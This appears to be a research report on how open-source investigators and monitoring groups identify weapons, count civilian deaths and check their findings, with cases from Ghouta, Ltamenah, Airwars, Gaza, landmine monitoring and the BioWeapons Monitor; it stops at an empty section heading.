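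Most traces are never completed. Between 2015 and 2019, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 trace requests and received 1,238 formal replies, or 40 per cent, although seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of the time. In 30 per cent of attempted traces, the records no longer existed or could not be accessed. The main international agreement on tracing small arms asks states to keep export records for at least 20 years, but 71 per cent of the recovered weapons that CAR could date were older than that. Electronic parts are newer, but they are hard to trace because manufacturers sell them by the million without serial numbers. CAR's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* reports that the chipmaker STMicroelectronics confirmed that a part from a Houthi drone was genuine and had shipped in late 2009, but that the company had kept no record of the recipient.

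Even a good trace usually stops one step before the army. CAR traced parts from North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine in 2024 to a European company, which had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong. For the March missile, the reported customers were three Chinese wholesalers. One had attended cross-border trade fairs with North Korea since at least 2009, and another had also bought parts found in missiles that September. These are strong leads, but no document records who handed the chips to a North Korean buyer. Hundreds of traces have led back to a handful of large distributors, and that pattern may be more useful to export officials than proof about one shipment.

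Component tracing therefore needs the object itself, with legible markings, and a seller who kept records. CAR can examine only the wreckage that authorities let it see, so its counts describe only a sample of the arsenal. For military AI, the method could reveal which processor and camera a drone carried, but not the software that ran on them.

### The Ghouta rockets

Investigators who can't examine wreckage in person may be able to identify it from pictures. They compare the shape of a fin, the number of bolts or the lettering on a casing with photographs of known munitions. In November 2023, the casualty-recording group Airwars and the consultancy Armament Research Services opened a free library of such photographs, the Open Source Munitions Portal. Its team told Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, that the portal held nearly a thousand images by March 2025 and that at least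 two munitions experts had reviewed each one.

No such library existed on 21 August 2013, when rockets struck Ghouta, an opposition-held area of suburbs around Damascus. They carried sarin, a nerve agent, and killed roughly 1,400 people (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The government and its opponents blamed each other. *Piecing together open source evidence from the Syrian Sarin attacks*, by Eliot Higgins, describes how he and others used public material to investigate who was responsible. Higgins founded Bellingcat in 2014.

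Investigators first had to identify the rockets. Videos from the eastern suburbs showed a type that even arms specialists barely knew, with the motor nearly intact and the front end torn open. Higgins had seen the same remains in footage of smaller alleged chemical attacks in Daraya and Adra, going back to December 2012. Local activists then posted dozens of close-up photographs with measurements. These showed an explosive charge big enough to break the casing but too small to destroy a building, and a filling port with a screw cap. The cap ruled out a gas, and the port was too small for loading a solid easily, so the warhead had probably held a liquid, which is consistent with sarin. Later videos showed an explosive version with no filling port and with black numbers instead of the chemical version's red ones. The rocket turned out to be called the Volcano.

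A different rocket had hit the western suburbs. A video showed UN inspectors examining one, and the investigators copied a strip of the inspectors' measuring tape from the footage and laid it across the image of the rocket. The rocket was 140 mm wide, which matched the M14, a Soviet design that can carry a sarin warhead. Human Rights Watch found records of past sales of this rocket to the Syrian government.

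The investigators next had to find where the rockets had landed. To geolocate a site, an investigator looks in the footage for things that don't move, such as a minaret, a water tower or a bend in a road, and searches satellite images for the same arrangement. Activists had reported 10 to 13 impact sites in the east, and Higgins and his colleagues found the exact positions of five Volcano rockets. They could also tell that three of these had come roughly from the north.

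To establish when a picture was taken, investigators first run a reverse image search to see whether it appeared online before the supposed event. Shadows can then help show the time of day. If a post of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s*, the sun's height above the horizon is the angle whose tangent is *h*/*s*, so a two-metre post with a two-metre shadow puts the sun at 45 degrees. At a known place and date, the sun reaches a given height at most twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. Investigators can also compare cloud, rain or snow in the picture with weather records to rule out other days. The Ghouta attack came in the dark, so the evidence for its timing came from dozens of images that separate groups posted across the city that morning.

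The rocket's range was harder to establish. One video showed pro-government fighters launching an explosive Volcano rocket and its impact in a single shot. Light arrives almost at once and sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so a six-second gap between flash and bang means a distance of roughly two kilometres. Two other researchers put the range at 2 to 2.5 kilometres.

This result contradicted an earlier account that also blamed the government. In September 2013 the *New York Times* and Human Rights Watch took the compass headings of two rockets from the UN report and extended the lines until they met at a base of elite government troops. A later *Times* story, reposted by TRANSCEND Media Service, explained that the base was too far away for a Volcano to have come from it. The M14 could still have come from a government base. *Attacks on Ghouta* (Human Rights Watch, 2013) mapped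 its possible launch zone from a minimum range of 3.8 kilometres and a maximum of 9.8, and several government bases were inside it.

Because the Volcano rocket had a short range, investigators had to establish who held the ground two kilometres north of the impacts. On a map that the US government had published, the nearest "regime dominant" areas were out of range. ANNA News, a Russian-language outlet travelling with Syrian government troops, had fixed cameras to tank turrets and posted more than twenty videos of an operation to seize a strip of land between two opposition districts. Bellingcat's *Identifying Government Positions During The August 21st Sarin Attacks* (2014) geolocated the videos and followed the advance up to 20 August 2013, the day before the attack. Opposition videos showed rebels shelling government checkpoints in the same strip. In late 2014 Google Earth added a satellite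 image from 24 August 2013 that showed tanks at those positions. All five geolocated rockets had landed within range of them.

People still dispute the launch point. A 2021 study by the website Rootclaim traced seven impacts back to a small insurgent-controlled area, also about two kilometres away, as the campaigning site Antiwar.com reported in *Syrian Insurgents Guilty of ‘Red Line’ 2013 Sarin Chemical Attack, Study Finds*. The two accounts agree on the range but disagree about the direction and who held which field. Investigators infer direction from how a rocket lies in the ground, and at two kilometres a ten-degree error moves the launch point by about 350 metres, which could put it on the other side of a broken front line.

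The evidence about the type of rocket is stronger. Several videos show government forces with Volcano launchers, and in the two years after the attack Higgins found no sign that the opposition had ever had one. In May 2026, after President Assad's fall, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent inspectors to Syria at the new government's invitation to resolve open questions about the old arsenal. They found an undeclared cache that included rockets of the type used in Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). This supports the identification that Higgins and others made from videos, but it doesn't show which field the rockets were launched from.

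To identify a weapon from images, investigators need a distinctive object that survived the blast and a photo or video that shows it with some of its surroundings. They also need samples to identify anything invisible. Higgins could show that the rockets probably held a liquid, but UN inspectors confirmed the sarin. Giancarlo Fiorella, Bellingcat's research director, warns that generative AI has made realistic fake footage much easier to produce. A forger could now make one convincing clip of a rocket fairly easily, but the Ghouta record would be much harder to fake because opposing sides filmed the same streets for months.

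### Teaching software to find a bomblet

A few dozen key videos came out of Ghouta, but millions came out of the Syrian war as a whole. The Syrian Archive, which the Berlin group Mnemonic maintains, holds more than 3 million videos with about 10 billion frames, too many for any team to watch. VFRAME, a project that the artist and technologist Adam Harvey started in 2017, trains software to search for particular weapons. In a 2022 pilot, it found more than 1,000 videos containing the RBK-250, an aircraft bomb that scatters smaller bombs, according to Harvey, Evans and LaPlace in *VFRAME*.

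Software that recognises munitions in images normally learns from thousands of labelled photographs, which don't exist for most munitions. *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (Harvey and LeBrun, 2023) describes a way around this for the 9N235 and the nearly identical 9N210, small finned bomblets that rockets have scattered across Ukraine. Only a few hundred pictures of these bomblets were online, and many were duplicates.

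To train the detector, its developers put a real bomblet without explosives on a turntable at a military disposal centre in Europe, took about 200 photographs and built a three-dimensional model accurate to less than a millimetre. They used the model to generate more than 10,000 training images, varying the light, camera lens, dirt, damage and surroundings. The software recorded the bomblet's position in each image, so nobody had to label it by hand. They then 3D-printed replicas, smeared them with mud and photographed them outdoors, because a detector trained only on computer graphics may fail on ordinary photographs.

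The detector found 2,076 of the 2,099 bomblets in the test set, or 98.9 per cent, and raised 63 false alarms, so 97 per cent of its detections were correct. The test was easier than searching an archive would be. Images containing replicas supplied 1,328 of the 2,099 examples, while social media, the source of most archive footage, supplied 44. The researchers kept the test set private, partly because field images can reveal sensitive locations, and warned that developers can too easily claim high success rates without a shared public test.

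Even a small error rate also produces many false alarms in a large archive. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one video in a hundred, and 1,000 videos in an archive of 3 million show the bomb. Reviewers would have to sort through about 30,000 false alarms along with the real finds. They can raise the confidence threshold and look at the surest matches first, as Harvey and LeBrun suggest, but a higher threshold will miss more videos of the bomb. Nobody has watched the whole Syrian Archive, so nobody knows how many RBK-250 videos the software missed.

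Harvey's later work has moved from archives towards the field. Since 2023 he has been supplying detection software and printable replicas to Ukraine's emergency service through the non-profit Tech 4 Tracing. The organization now offers landmine detectors that run offline on a device and tools for searching video archives, and it is building a reference set for the stamps on cartridge bases. Its home page gives no test results. Hard tests are still needed. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that researchers at Binghamton University reached the same conclusion about detecting mines from the air, and that they emphasize testing on images unlike the ones used in training.

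At the University of Maryland, Cody Buntain trains models to flag weapons and insignia in large collections of social media images. *When the Feed Becomes the Front Line*, from the university's College of Information, describes his finding that the timing of weapon images online can correlate with independent records of fighting. Buntain also warns that in poorer places the most powerful or organised groups tend to post most of the available material. A detector can't correct for that, and it can find a weapon only if somebody filmed it, the recording survived and the weapon has a recognisable shape. A bomblet can be too damaged for VFRAME's detector to recognise, because without its nose and fins it is just a metal tube.

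### What a satellite can see, and how often

Satellite images can show only traces that are large, in the open and still there when the satellite next passes. Resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, determines whether an analyst can make out an object such as a tank, which is about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide.

| Satellites | Ground per pixel | Size of a tank in the image | How often they see a site |
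|---|---|---|---|
| The sharpest from Vantor (formerly Maxar) | About 30 cm | About 23 by 12 pixels | When the company or a customer points one at it |
| Planet Labs' main fleet | About 3 m | About 2 pixels by 1 | Roughly daily |
| The European Union's Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Less than one pixel | About every five days, free of charge |

An analyst can usually tell a tank from a truck in a satellite image with 30-centimetre resolution. At three metres the tank is a blur, but a new road, a trench system or a burnt village is still clear. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) used this coarser imagery, from the company Planet, to find fire damage. Its method uses a neural network to compress each patch of an image into a short numerical code, then looks for patches whose code has changed since an earlier image. This detected fire damage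 better than older techniques did, though it can't show who lit the fire. Using more colour bands or several images in a row helped only modestly.

How often a satellite takes images matters as much as how sharp they are. A daily image captures one moment, usually in mid-morning, and cloud can block the view. It will miss a launcher that arrives at dusk and leaves before dawn. Satellite images are best for tracking things that take months to build, such as missile silos. In the Ghouta case, the useful image was taken three days after the attack and published more than a year later. It helped because the tanks were still in the same positions. Satellites can also photograph a drone factory or a test range, but their images won't show whether an old drone has new software.

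Satellite companies decide who may buy their images, and governments can influence those decisions. In March 2025, during Ukraine's war with Russia, the United States suspended Ukrainian users' accounts on a government system that shares commercial satellite images with partners, then restored them within days. Independent researchers lost far more access a year later, during the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran.

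Early in March 2026 Planet Labs and Vantor restricted images of the Middle East. Both have US government contracts but said that no government had ordered the restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied and NATO personnel and civilians. It first delayed new images by 14 days, but on 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely because the US government had asked all providers to do so, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The Columbia Journalism Review obtained the wording of Planet's email, which called the request voluntary and backdated the cut-off to 8 March.

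The stated reason has some merit, since a fresh image of an air base could help someone aim a missile at it. But an indefinite hold also covers images too old to help with targeting, and the government that asked for it was a party to the war. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) noted press reports that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible for a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Outsiders checking such a finding would want images from before and after the strike, but they could no longer get them from Planet for strikes after the cut-off date.

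An American request doesn't bind suppliers in other countries or Sentinel-2, so researchers can turn to them. At ten metres to a pixel, Sentinel-2 would show that a large building had burned but not the hole a single missile made in the roof.

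## How accurate are these networks, and why are they believed?

Outside investigators' findings are easiest to check when someone with better access later studies the same event. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has done this several times in Syria. It obtains samples, interviews witnesses and can ask governments for records. The rockets it found in 2026 confirmed the outside work on Ghouta, and its reports on other Syrian attacks show what outsiders got right and what they missed.

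### The bomb at Ltamenah

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun killed dozens of people. The little recorded wreckage included a round metal filling cap. A joint UN–OPCW inquiry called the cap "uniquely consistent with a Syrian chemical aerial bomb", but no public source showed what such a bomb looked like. Bellingcat's *The Open Source Hunt for Syria's Favourite Sarin Bomb* (2020) describes how the group worked it out.

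That October the OPCW's director said that samples from an attack on Ltamenah on 30 March had also contained sarin. Bellingcat's investigators went back to the Ltamenah videos and saw a cap that looked the same. When the OPCW published photographs and measurements of the debris, the dimensions of the caps matched exactly.

The bomb's name came from a diagram that Russia, Syria's ally, showed at a press conference on 2 November 2017. Russian officials were arguing that Syria was not responsible for Khan Sheikhoun, and the diagram gave the dimensions of two Syrian chemical bombs. The tail wreckage from Ltamenah matched the fin arrangement of one of them, the M4000, and roughly matched its width of 460 millimetres. In 2019 a reader sent Bellingcat a video from April 2013 of what looked like a complete M4000. The investigators knew that the filling cap was 107 millimetres wide, used it for scale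 and again got a width of 460 millimetres. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructs events from images, measured the bomb separately and got the same result.

In April 2020 the OPCW's attribution team confirmed that the bomb of 30 March was an M4000. It also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force jet had dropped an M4000 filled with sarin on Ltamenah on 24 March, affecting at least 16 people (OPCW, 2020). In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared bombs matching those used in Ltamenah and Khan Sheikhoun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

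The evidence for the bomb's identity is now very good, but the OPCW's agreement is only partly independent because Bellingcat had relied on the OPCW's measurements. The outsiders also missed the bombing of 24 March. Opposition groups had not covered it, so open-source investigators had almost nothing to find.

After an attack on Saraqib in February 2018, Bellingcat used public footage to work out where two chlorine cylinders had landed. OPCW investigators identified the same place from witness statements and physical evidence. But they also found that sarin or something like it was very likely present, according to Bellingcat's *What the OPCW-FFM Report on the Saraqib Chlorine Attack Tells Us* (2018).

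In April 2018, Bellingcat counted at least 34 bodies in footage of one apartment building in Douma, according to *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (Bellingcat, 2019). Medical groups reported symptoms that suggested a nerve agent, but the OPCW found no trace of one and concluded that the weapon was probably chlorine. In 2023 its attribution team blamed the Syrian air force and put the number of dead at 43.

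Outsiders were therefore reliable on where weapons fell and what they looked like, but less reliable on the chemical itself. Bellingcat published these comparisons of its own work and may have left out less flattering ones. An official finding does not end an argument, either. New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked* recounts how Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN–OPCW inquiry in 2017 and then opposed the creation of the team that replaced it. Military AI has no inspectorate, so outsiders' mistakes about it may go uncorrected for longer.

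### Two counts of the same air war

Totals are harder to check than single attacks because nobody has the full list. The British group Airwars has recorded civilian deaths from the US-led coalition's air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014. Its first major report, *Cause For Concern* (Woods and Haddad, 2015), drew on six months' work by two researchers, one in Baghdad covering Iraq and one in London covering Syria. Airwars collects local news, social media posts and the records of Syrian and Iraqi monitoring groups, then grades each incident.

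| Airwars' grade | What it means | Incidents | Civilian deaths alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or Fair | The coalition admitted it, or at least two credible sources reported it and the coalition had declared strikes nearby | 1,561 | 8,264–13,360 |
| Weak | Usually a single source | 435 | 2,397–2,821 |
| Contested | Sources blame different forces | 784 | 7,879–12,584 |
| Discounted | The dead were probably fighters, or someone else was probably responsible | 229 | 693–1,076 |

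Airwars uses only the first row as its estimate. The coalition's own figure is 1,475 deaths in 368 incidents, according to Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, so Airwars' estimate is 5.5 to 9 times as high.

Most of the gap comes from incidents that the coalition does not accept. Airwars counts more than four times as many incidents, with an average of between 5.3 and 8.6 deaths in each, compared with the coalition's 4.0. The coalition checks an allegation against its strike logs, aircraft video and intelligence, and accepts it if a coalition strike more likely than not killed civilians. It seldom visited the site or spoke to survivors, and aircraft video doesn't show a family inside a house. Airwars starts from the reports of neighbours and relatives, but it has no access to the strike logs. Iraqi, Russian or Syrian aircraft may therefore have caused some of its "Fair" incidents,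 and some of the people whom relatives call civilians may have been fighters.

The coalition's records also have gaps. In May 2018 Britain admitted that its forces had killed one civilian in eastern Syria two months earlier. The *Guardian* and Airwars could not find the strike in the coalition's casualty records or in a list of British attacks that had killed militants. The Netherlands did not accept responsibility for a June 2015 strike on Hawijah, Iraq, until November 2019. Local people say the strike killed at least 70 civilians.

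For a 2017 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five of the coalition strikes among them had killed civilians. Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, an archived page, gives a total of about 34,800 coalition strikes. On that total, the coalition's 368 incidents would be about one strike in 95, and Airwars' 1,561 about one in 22. Khan and Gopal visited only a few districts, so their rate can't simply be applied to the whole campaign. But it suggests that Airwars, which can't count deaths that nobody mentioned online, missed many, as the coalition did.

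The two counts have moved a little closer, partly because of Airwars' work. In early 2018 the coalition admitted 841 deaths, while Airwars estimated at least 6,137, more than seven times as many, according to Middle East Eye's *Thousands of civilian deaths left unassessed in Iraq and Syria*. The coalition's admissions during 2019 added at least 220 deaths, and Airwars had reported more than half of the incidents involved. The US military later gave Airwars coordinates for nearly all the incidents it had confirmed, which allowed the group to locate 341 of them, according to Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL*.

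### Estimating the names on no list

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many deaths everyone has missed. Suppose that one group lists 400 dead, another lists 300, and 150 names appear on both. The second group found 150 of the first group's 400, or 37.5 per cent. If it also found 37.5 per cent of all the dead, its 300 names are 37.5 per cent of the total, which must be 800:

400 × 300 / 150 = 800

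Together the lists contain 550 different names, so about 250 deaths are on neither. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, because biologists use it to estimate animal populations. The biologists mark some animals, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If both groups copy names from the same Facebook pages, the overlap might rise to 200, and the estimate would fall to 600. If one group works mainly in the north and the other mainly in the south, the overlap might be only 100, and the estimate would rise to 1,200. The estimate would also rise, from 800 to 1,000, if researchers missed 30 shared names because the lists spelled them differently.

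*Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used three lists, two of which had drawn on social media and so were not fully independent. The third list made it possible to allow for some dependence by comparing the overlaps between each pair of lists. The paper still warns that perhaps none of the lists' compilers had enough people in smaller towns and outlying regions to learn of deaths there. More lists can't solve that problem if they all miss the same deaths.

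In January 2025 the *Lancet* published a capture–recapture study of Gaza by Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues. They matched names from hospital records, an online form for relatives to report deaths, and social media obituaries. They estimated that 64,260 people had died of traumatic injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024 (95 per cent confidence interval 55,298 to 78,525). LSHTM, the London public health school where they worked, said that the health ministry in Hamas-run Gaza had undercounted these deaths by 41 per cent. The study extended earlier work by the monitoring group Airwars, which in 2024 had compared the victims' names it had gathered online with the ministry's list and found about three-quarters of them there.

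The ministry had produced two of the three lists, so they were not fully independent of each other or of the official count. The range also depended on the choice of statistical model, and plausible models gave figures from 47,457 to 88,332. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths and had no part in the study, told the NZ Herald that the study convinced him the true toll was higher than the official one, but that he thought the result was "a lot more uncertain than I think comes out in the paper".

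Spagat then helped run a separate test, a survey of 2,000 households in Gaza around the turn of 2025 (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026, *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*). Interviewers asked who had lived in each household on 6 October 2023 and what had happened to each person since. The researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with a range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure was 49,090, about 35 per cent lower.

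The survey and the *Lancet* study cover different periods, so their totals can't be compared directly, but their estimates of the ministry's undercount can. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates total deaths by dividing reported deaths by the share that gets reported. If the ministry was still missing 41 per cent of deaths in January 2025, its count of 49,090 would imply a true number of about 83,200 (49,090 / 0.59), which is within the survey's range but near the top.

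The survey also has weaknesses. Interviewers couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, although they sampled people displaced from those areas, and they couldn't interview households with no surviving adult. One team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths in the sample. Without that team's data the estimate falls to 64,100, still well above the ministry's figure. Two methods with different weaknesses both found a large undercount, which is much better evidence than either alone, and neither method supports the claim that the ministry inflated its total.

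### A hundred and ten million mines

In the 1990s UN agencies, governments and campaigners often said there were 110 million landmines in the ground. Nobody had counted the mines, and a high figure helped everyone who was asking for money or a ban. *The roles of civil society in the development of standards* (Rappert, Moyes and colleagues, 2012) cites the number as a case of extrapolating from limited data until the result was accepted as fact.

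The high figure was corrected slowly and piecemeal. In 1998 the US State Department, which had helped to spread it, reduced its estimate to between 60 and 70 million landmines, though this was also uncertain. Clearance workers came to prefer measures that could be checked, such as the area of contaminated land and the number of casualties. The *New York Times* was more open about correcting its error over where the Ghouta rockets were launched, which it did in a later article.

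Casualty counts can also differ without either being an error. For 2025, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor provisionally recorded 296 casualties in Nigeria, while the Nigerian government reported 577. The Monitor took its count from a database of conflict events and described it as a conservative minimum. It also said that air strikes and artillery, which it doesn't count, had caused a third of the incidents behind the government's number. If casualties were spread evenly across incidents, removing that third would still leave about 385, so the difference in definition would explain only part of the gap. Readers can work this out because the Monitor published the government's figure and its source.

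### Files that a court could use

People believe monitors largely because others can check their work. Spagat and colleagues registered their plan before the survey and published the data and code. A sceptical reader can reject every Airwars incident graded below "Confirmed" and still have a usable list. Many investigators write to the accused government or company before publishing, and report the answer. This right of reply can expose a mistake before publication. A failure to reply is also informative, although a ministry may say nothing simply because the matter is secret.

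Online evidence also has to survive long enough for someone to check it. An archivist saves a video and computes its hash, a short string of characters (64 with the common SHA-256 method) derived from the file's contents. Altering a single pixel changes the hash, so a lawyer can recompute it ten years later to see whether the file has changed. The hash can't show that the video was genuine when the archivist saved it.

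In 2020 the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN Human Rights Office issued the Berkeley Protocol, a guide for open-source investigators whose findings may reach a court. Investigators who follow it keep each item's web address, the page's source code, an image of the whole page, the media file, any data embedded in it and a hash, and record who collected the item and when. The guide also covers how to plan a search, protect the people in the footage and test rival explanations. The Protocol isn't binding on courts, but judges can compare an investigator's work with it, and defence lawyers can use it to identify steps the investigator may have skipped.

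The International Criminal Court had already used such material in August 2017, when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murdering 33 people, based partly on videos of killings that had appeared on social media. To issue a warrant, judges need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a suspect committed a crime, the same phrase that the OPCW's team uses, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021, so no defence lawyer challenged the videos at a trial.

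Some governments have begun to accept outsiders' methods too. In April 2026 a British defence ministry review recommended using more open-source intelligence to track civilian harm. Airwars said the review showed that the ministry lacked adequate tools of its own. Three months earlier, Airwars had reported that a tribunal hearing its case against the ministry found that the lack of published policies on civilian harm may "undermine public confidence".

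### Monitors with a cause

Most monitors advocate for a cause. Airwars says its emphasis has always been "working on behalf of affected civilians", and the Landmine Monitor belongs to a campaign to ban the weapons it tracks. Critics argue that such groups can't be neutral and may choose cases that help their cause, trust witnesses from the side they favour and report the higher of two numbers. The estimate of 110 million mines supports that suspicion.

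One reply is that governments are interested parties too, and often have less evidence. Rappert and colleagues point out that states attack the methods of nongovernmental groups while offering no data of their own. Britain had repeatedly said that it weighed the military benefits of cluster munitions against the risks to civilians, but in 2005 it could not cite any data it had gathered on their humanitarian effects. Two of the four ran Article 36, a campaigning organisation, so they were defending their own line of work, but the British example still holds.

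Campaigners can also work with people who don't share their aims. During negotiations on a cluster munitions ban, some governments argued that bomblets that destroy themselves if they fail to explode were safe enough to keep. In 2007 Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that supported a ban, and the Norwegian military's research establishment published a study of one such bomblet, the M85, that challenged this claim. Because the military's researchers took part, a defence ministry could hardly dismiss the study as the work of activists. According to Rappert and colleagues, it helped policymakers decide the question.

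Findings that go against a group's sympathies are further evidence of its good faith. For example, the Landmine Monitor lists Ukraine as violating the treaty's rules on stockpiles, although critics fairly point out that its wording on Izium is softer.

These replies work better for individual findings than for the choice of what to investigate. A group might be right about every strike it examines and still mislead readers if it examines one air force far more closely than another. Donors can cause the same problem. Groups can fix this by searching for every party's conduct in the same way and publishing the searches that found nothing, but few do. Until they do, readers have more reason to trust a monitor's account of an incident than its ranking of countries.

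### Fakes and missing files

Easily made forgeries now reach very large audiences. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's verification team found that the three most viewed fake videos it had identified had more than 100 million views combined. In January 2026, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, AI-generated pictures of the arrest drew millions of views.

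Experienced investigators can still catch many of these fakes. A fake street often fails to match satellite images, and a real explosion in a city usually appears in several people's videos. In a remote place with only one witness, though, there may be no second video to compare. Some companies hide a watermark in the images their software generates, but a forger can choose software that adds none. Checking fakes takes hours, which leaves monitors less time for real attacks.

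Fakes also make it easier to dismiss authentic pictures. In August 2025 social media users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, about an Agence France-Presse photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza. Grok wrongly identified her as a child photographed in Yemen years earlier. Some users then accused a French member of parliament of spreading disinformation by sharing the picture. The agency could defend the picture because its own photographer had taken it, but one from an anonymous account would have been much harder to defend.

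Platforms are deleting authentic material. In October 2025 YouTube removed the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, after the United States imposed sanctions on them. The channels held more than 700 videos. Copies of some survive elsewhere, but links in old reports may no longer work, and a copy without its original page lacks the upload date and the uploader's description. In Bellingcat's Ltamenah case, the clip that first linked the two sarin attacks has also disappeared from the site where investigators found it.

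Archives such as Mnemonic's protect against both problems if somebody saves the file early. If an independent party recorded a video's hash in 2013, the video can't have come from a 2026 image generator, so the old Syrian footage may become more valuable as forgeries improve. For new footage, investigators increasingly need the original file from the person who filmed it, who may be in danger if identified.

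## How has outside monitoring fared with weapons programmes that are hidden?

Investigators of the Ghouta and Ltamenah attacks started from wreckage that people had filmed, and landmine monitors start from injuries. A weapon in a laboratory or an underground store leaves neither, so outsiders must find the programme before they can judge it. University researchers found missile silos in China this way in 2021. Outsiders have often learned of secret biological weapons programmes only after they ended.

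### Weapons that grow

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists 189 member states. No international organisation carries out the treaty, and the support unit has about four staff. A member can complain to the UN Security Council if it suspects another of cheating, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. No member had complained by 2019, according to Filippa Lentzos's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

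Inspectors of chemical plants can compare what goes in with what comes out, but that doesn't work for living organisms. A bacterium that divided every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if its food lasted, so a government that keeps one small vial doesn't need a stockpile. The equipment is also ambiguous, since a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Some newer factories use disposable tanks and can switch quickly between products (UNIDIR, 2022).

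Researchers believe about 25 states ran offensive biological weapons programmes during the past century, and they identified many of them only after the programmes had closed. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty banning these weapons and broke it from the start. In 1979 anthrax killed people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed infected meat, while the United States and Britain suspected a leak from a weapons plant. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s.

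In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and most of the places were in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The team concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the laboratory. Russia acknowledged the old programme the same year. Despite his expertise, Meselson had earlier accepted the false official story, and he found the evidence against it once he could visit the city and interview the victims' families.

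### Nineteen countries and no violations

The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network that several nongovernmental organisations launched in 2003, tried to do for the Biological Weapons Convention what the Landmine Monitor does for the mine ban. Groups from South Africa, Germany, India and Britain took up the idea in 2008, and the project's first *BioWeapons Monitor* came out in December 2010. *BioWeapons Monitor 2012* covered eight countries. The fifth edition, *BioWeapons Monitor 2014*, covered nineteen, including the United States, Russia, China and India.

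Each country's chapter listed the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, the vaccine factories, research that others could easily misuse, unusual outbreaks of disease, the relevant laws and past accusations. These topics follow from what a weapons programme would need. A vaccine factory can grow germs in bulk, and an accident in a secret laboratory might show up as an unusual outbreak, as it did in Sverdlovsk. The writers used public sources and put questions to ministries, companies, research institutes and scientific societies. Governments could comment before publication.

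The writers were less local, and in one case less independent, than those of a typical monitoring network. One analyst at an organisation in Virginia wrote the chapters on Australia, China, South Korea and the United States. The Czech chapter's writer worked for the State Office for Nuclear Safety, a government agency.

The 2014 edition reported "no evidence of non-compliance" in any of the nineteen countries. This is weak evidence that none of them had a secret programme, because a government hiding one would keep it out of the sources the writers consulted. The same method would probably have produced the same result for the Soviet Union in 1985. Since 2021 the US government has said that Russia has an offensive biological programme. Russia denies it, and the US has not published evidence that outsiders could use to settle the question.

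The *BioWeapons Monitor* was more useful as an inventory. It reported 34 working laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, in twelve of the nineteen countries, but its own list supports only 32 in ten countries. The list adds up to 35, but one laboratory in China had not yet opened and two in Japan were running at a lower level. Readers can find the mistake because the editors printed the list, and few other publications at the time had listed so many countries' laboratories together.

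The fifth edition mentioned later ones, but no further annual volume seems to have appeared. The project's home page advertises an online "Monitor 2.0", and Richard Guthrie, who produces CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) and similar bulletins, still writes the project's reports from the treaty's meetings. The project does not appear to have said why the country reports stopped, but a lack of money is a likely reason, since the fifth edition depended on grants from Norway and Switzerland. CIDRAP's *Biodefense research watchdog group disbands* (2008) reports that the Sunshine Project, which had exposed safety breaches at American biodefence laboratories, closed after its director failed to find enough funders. Donors may also be reluctant to fund a yearly volume that finds no violations, even if its inventory is good.

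### What governments declare about their laboratories

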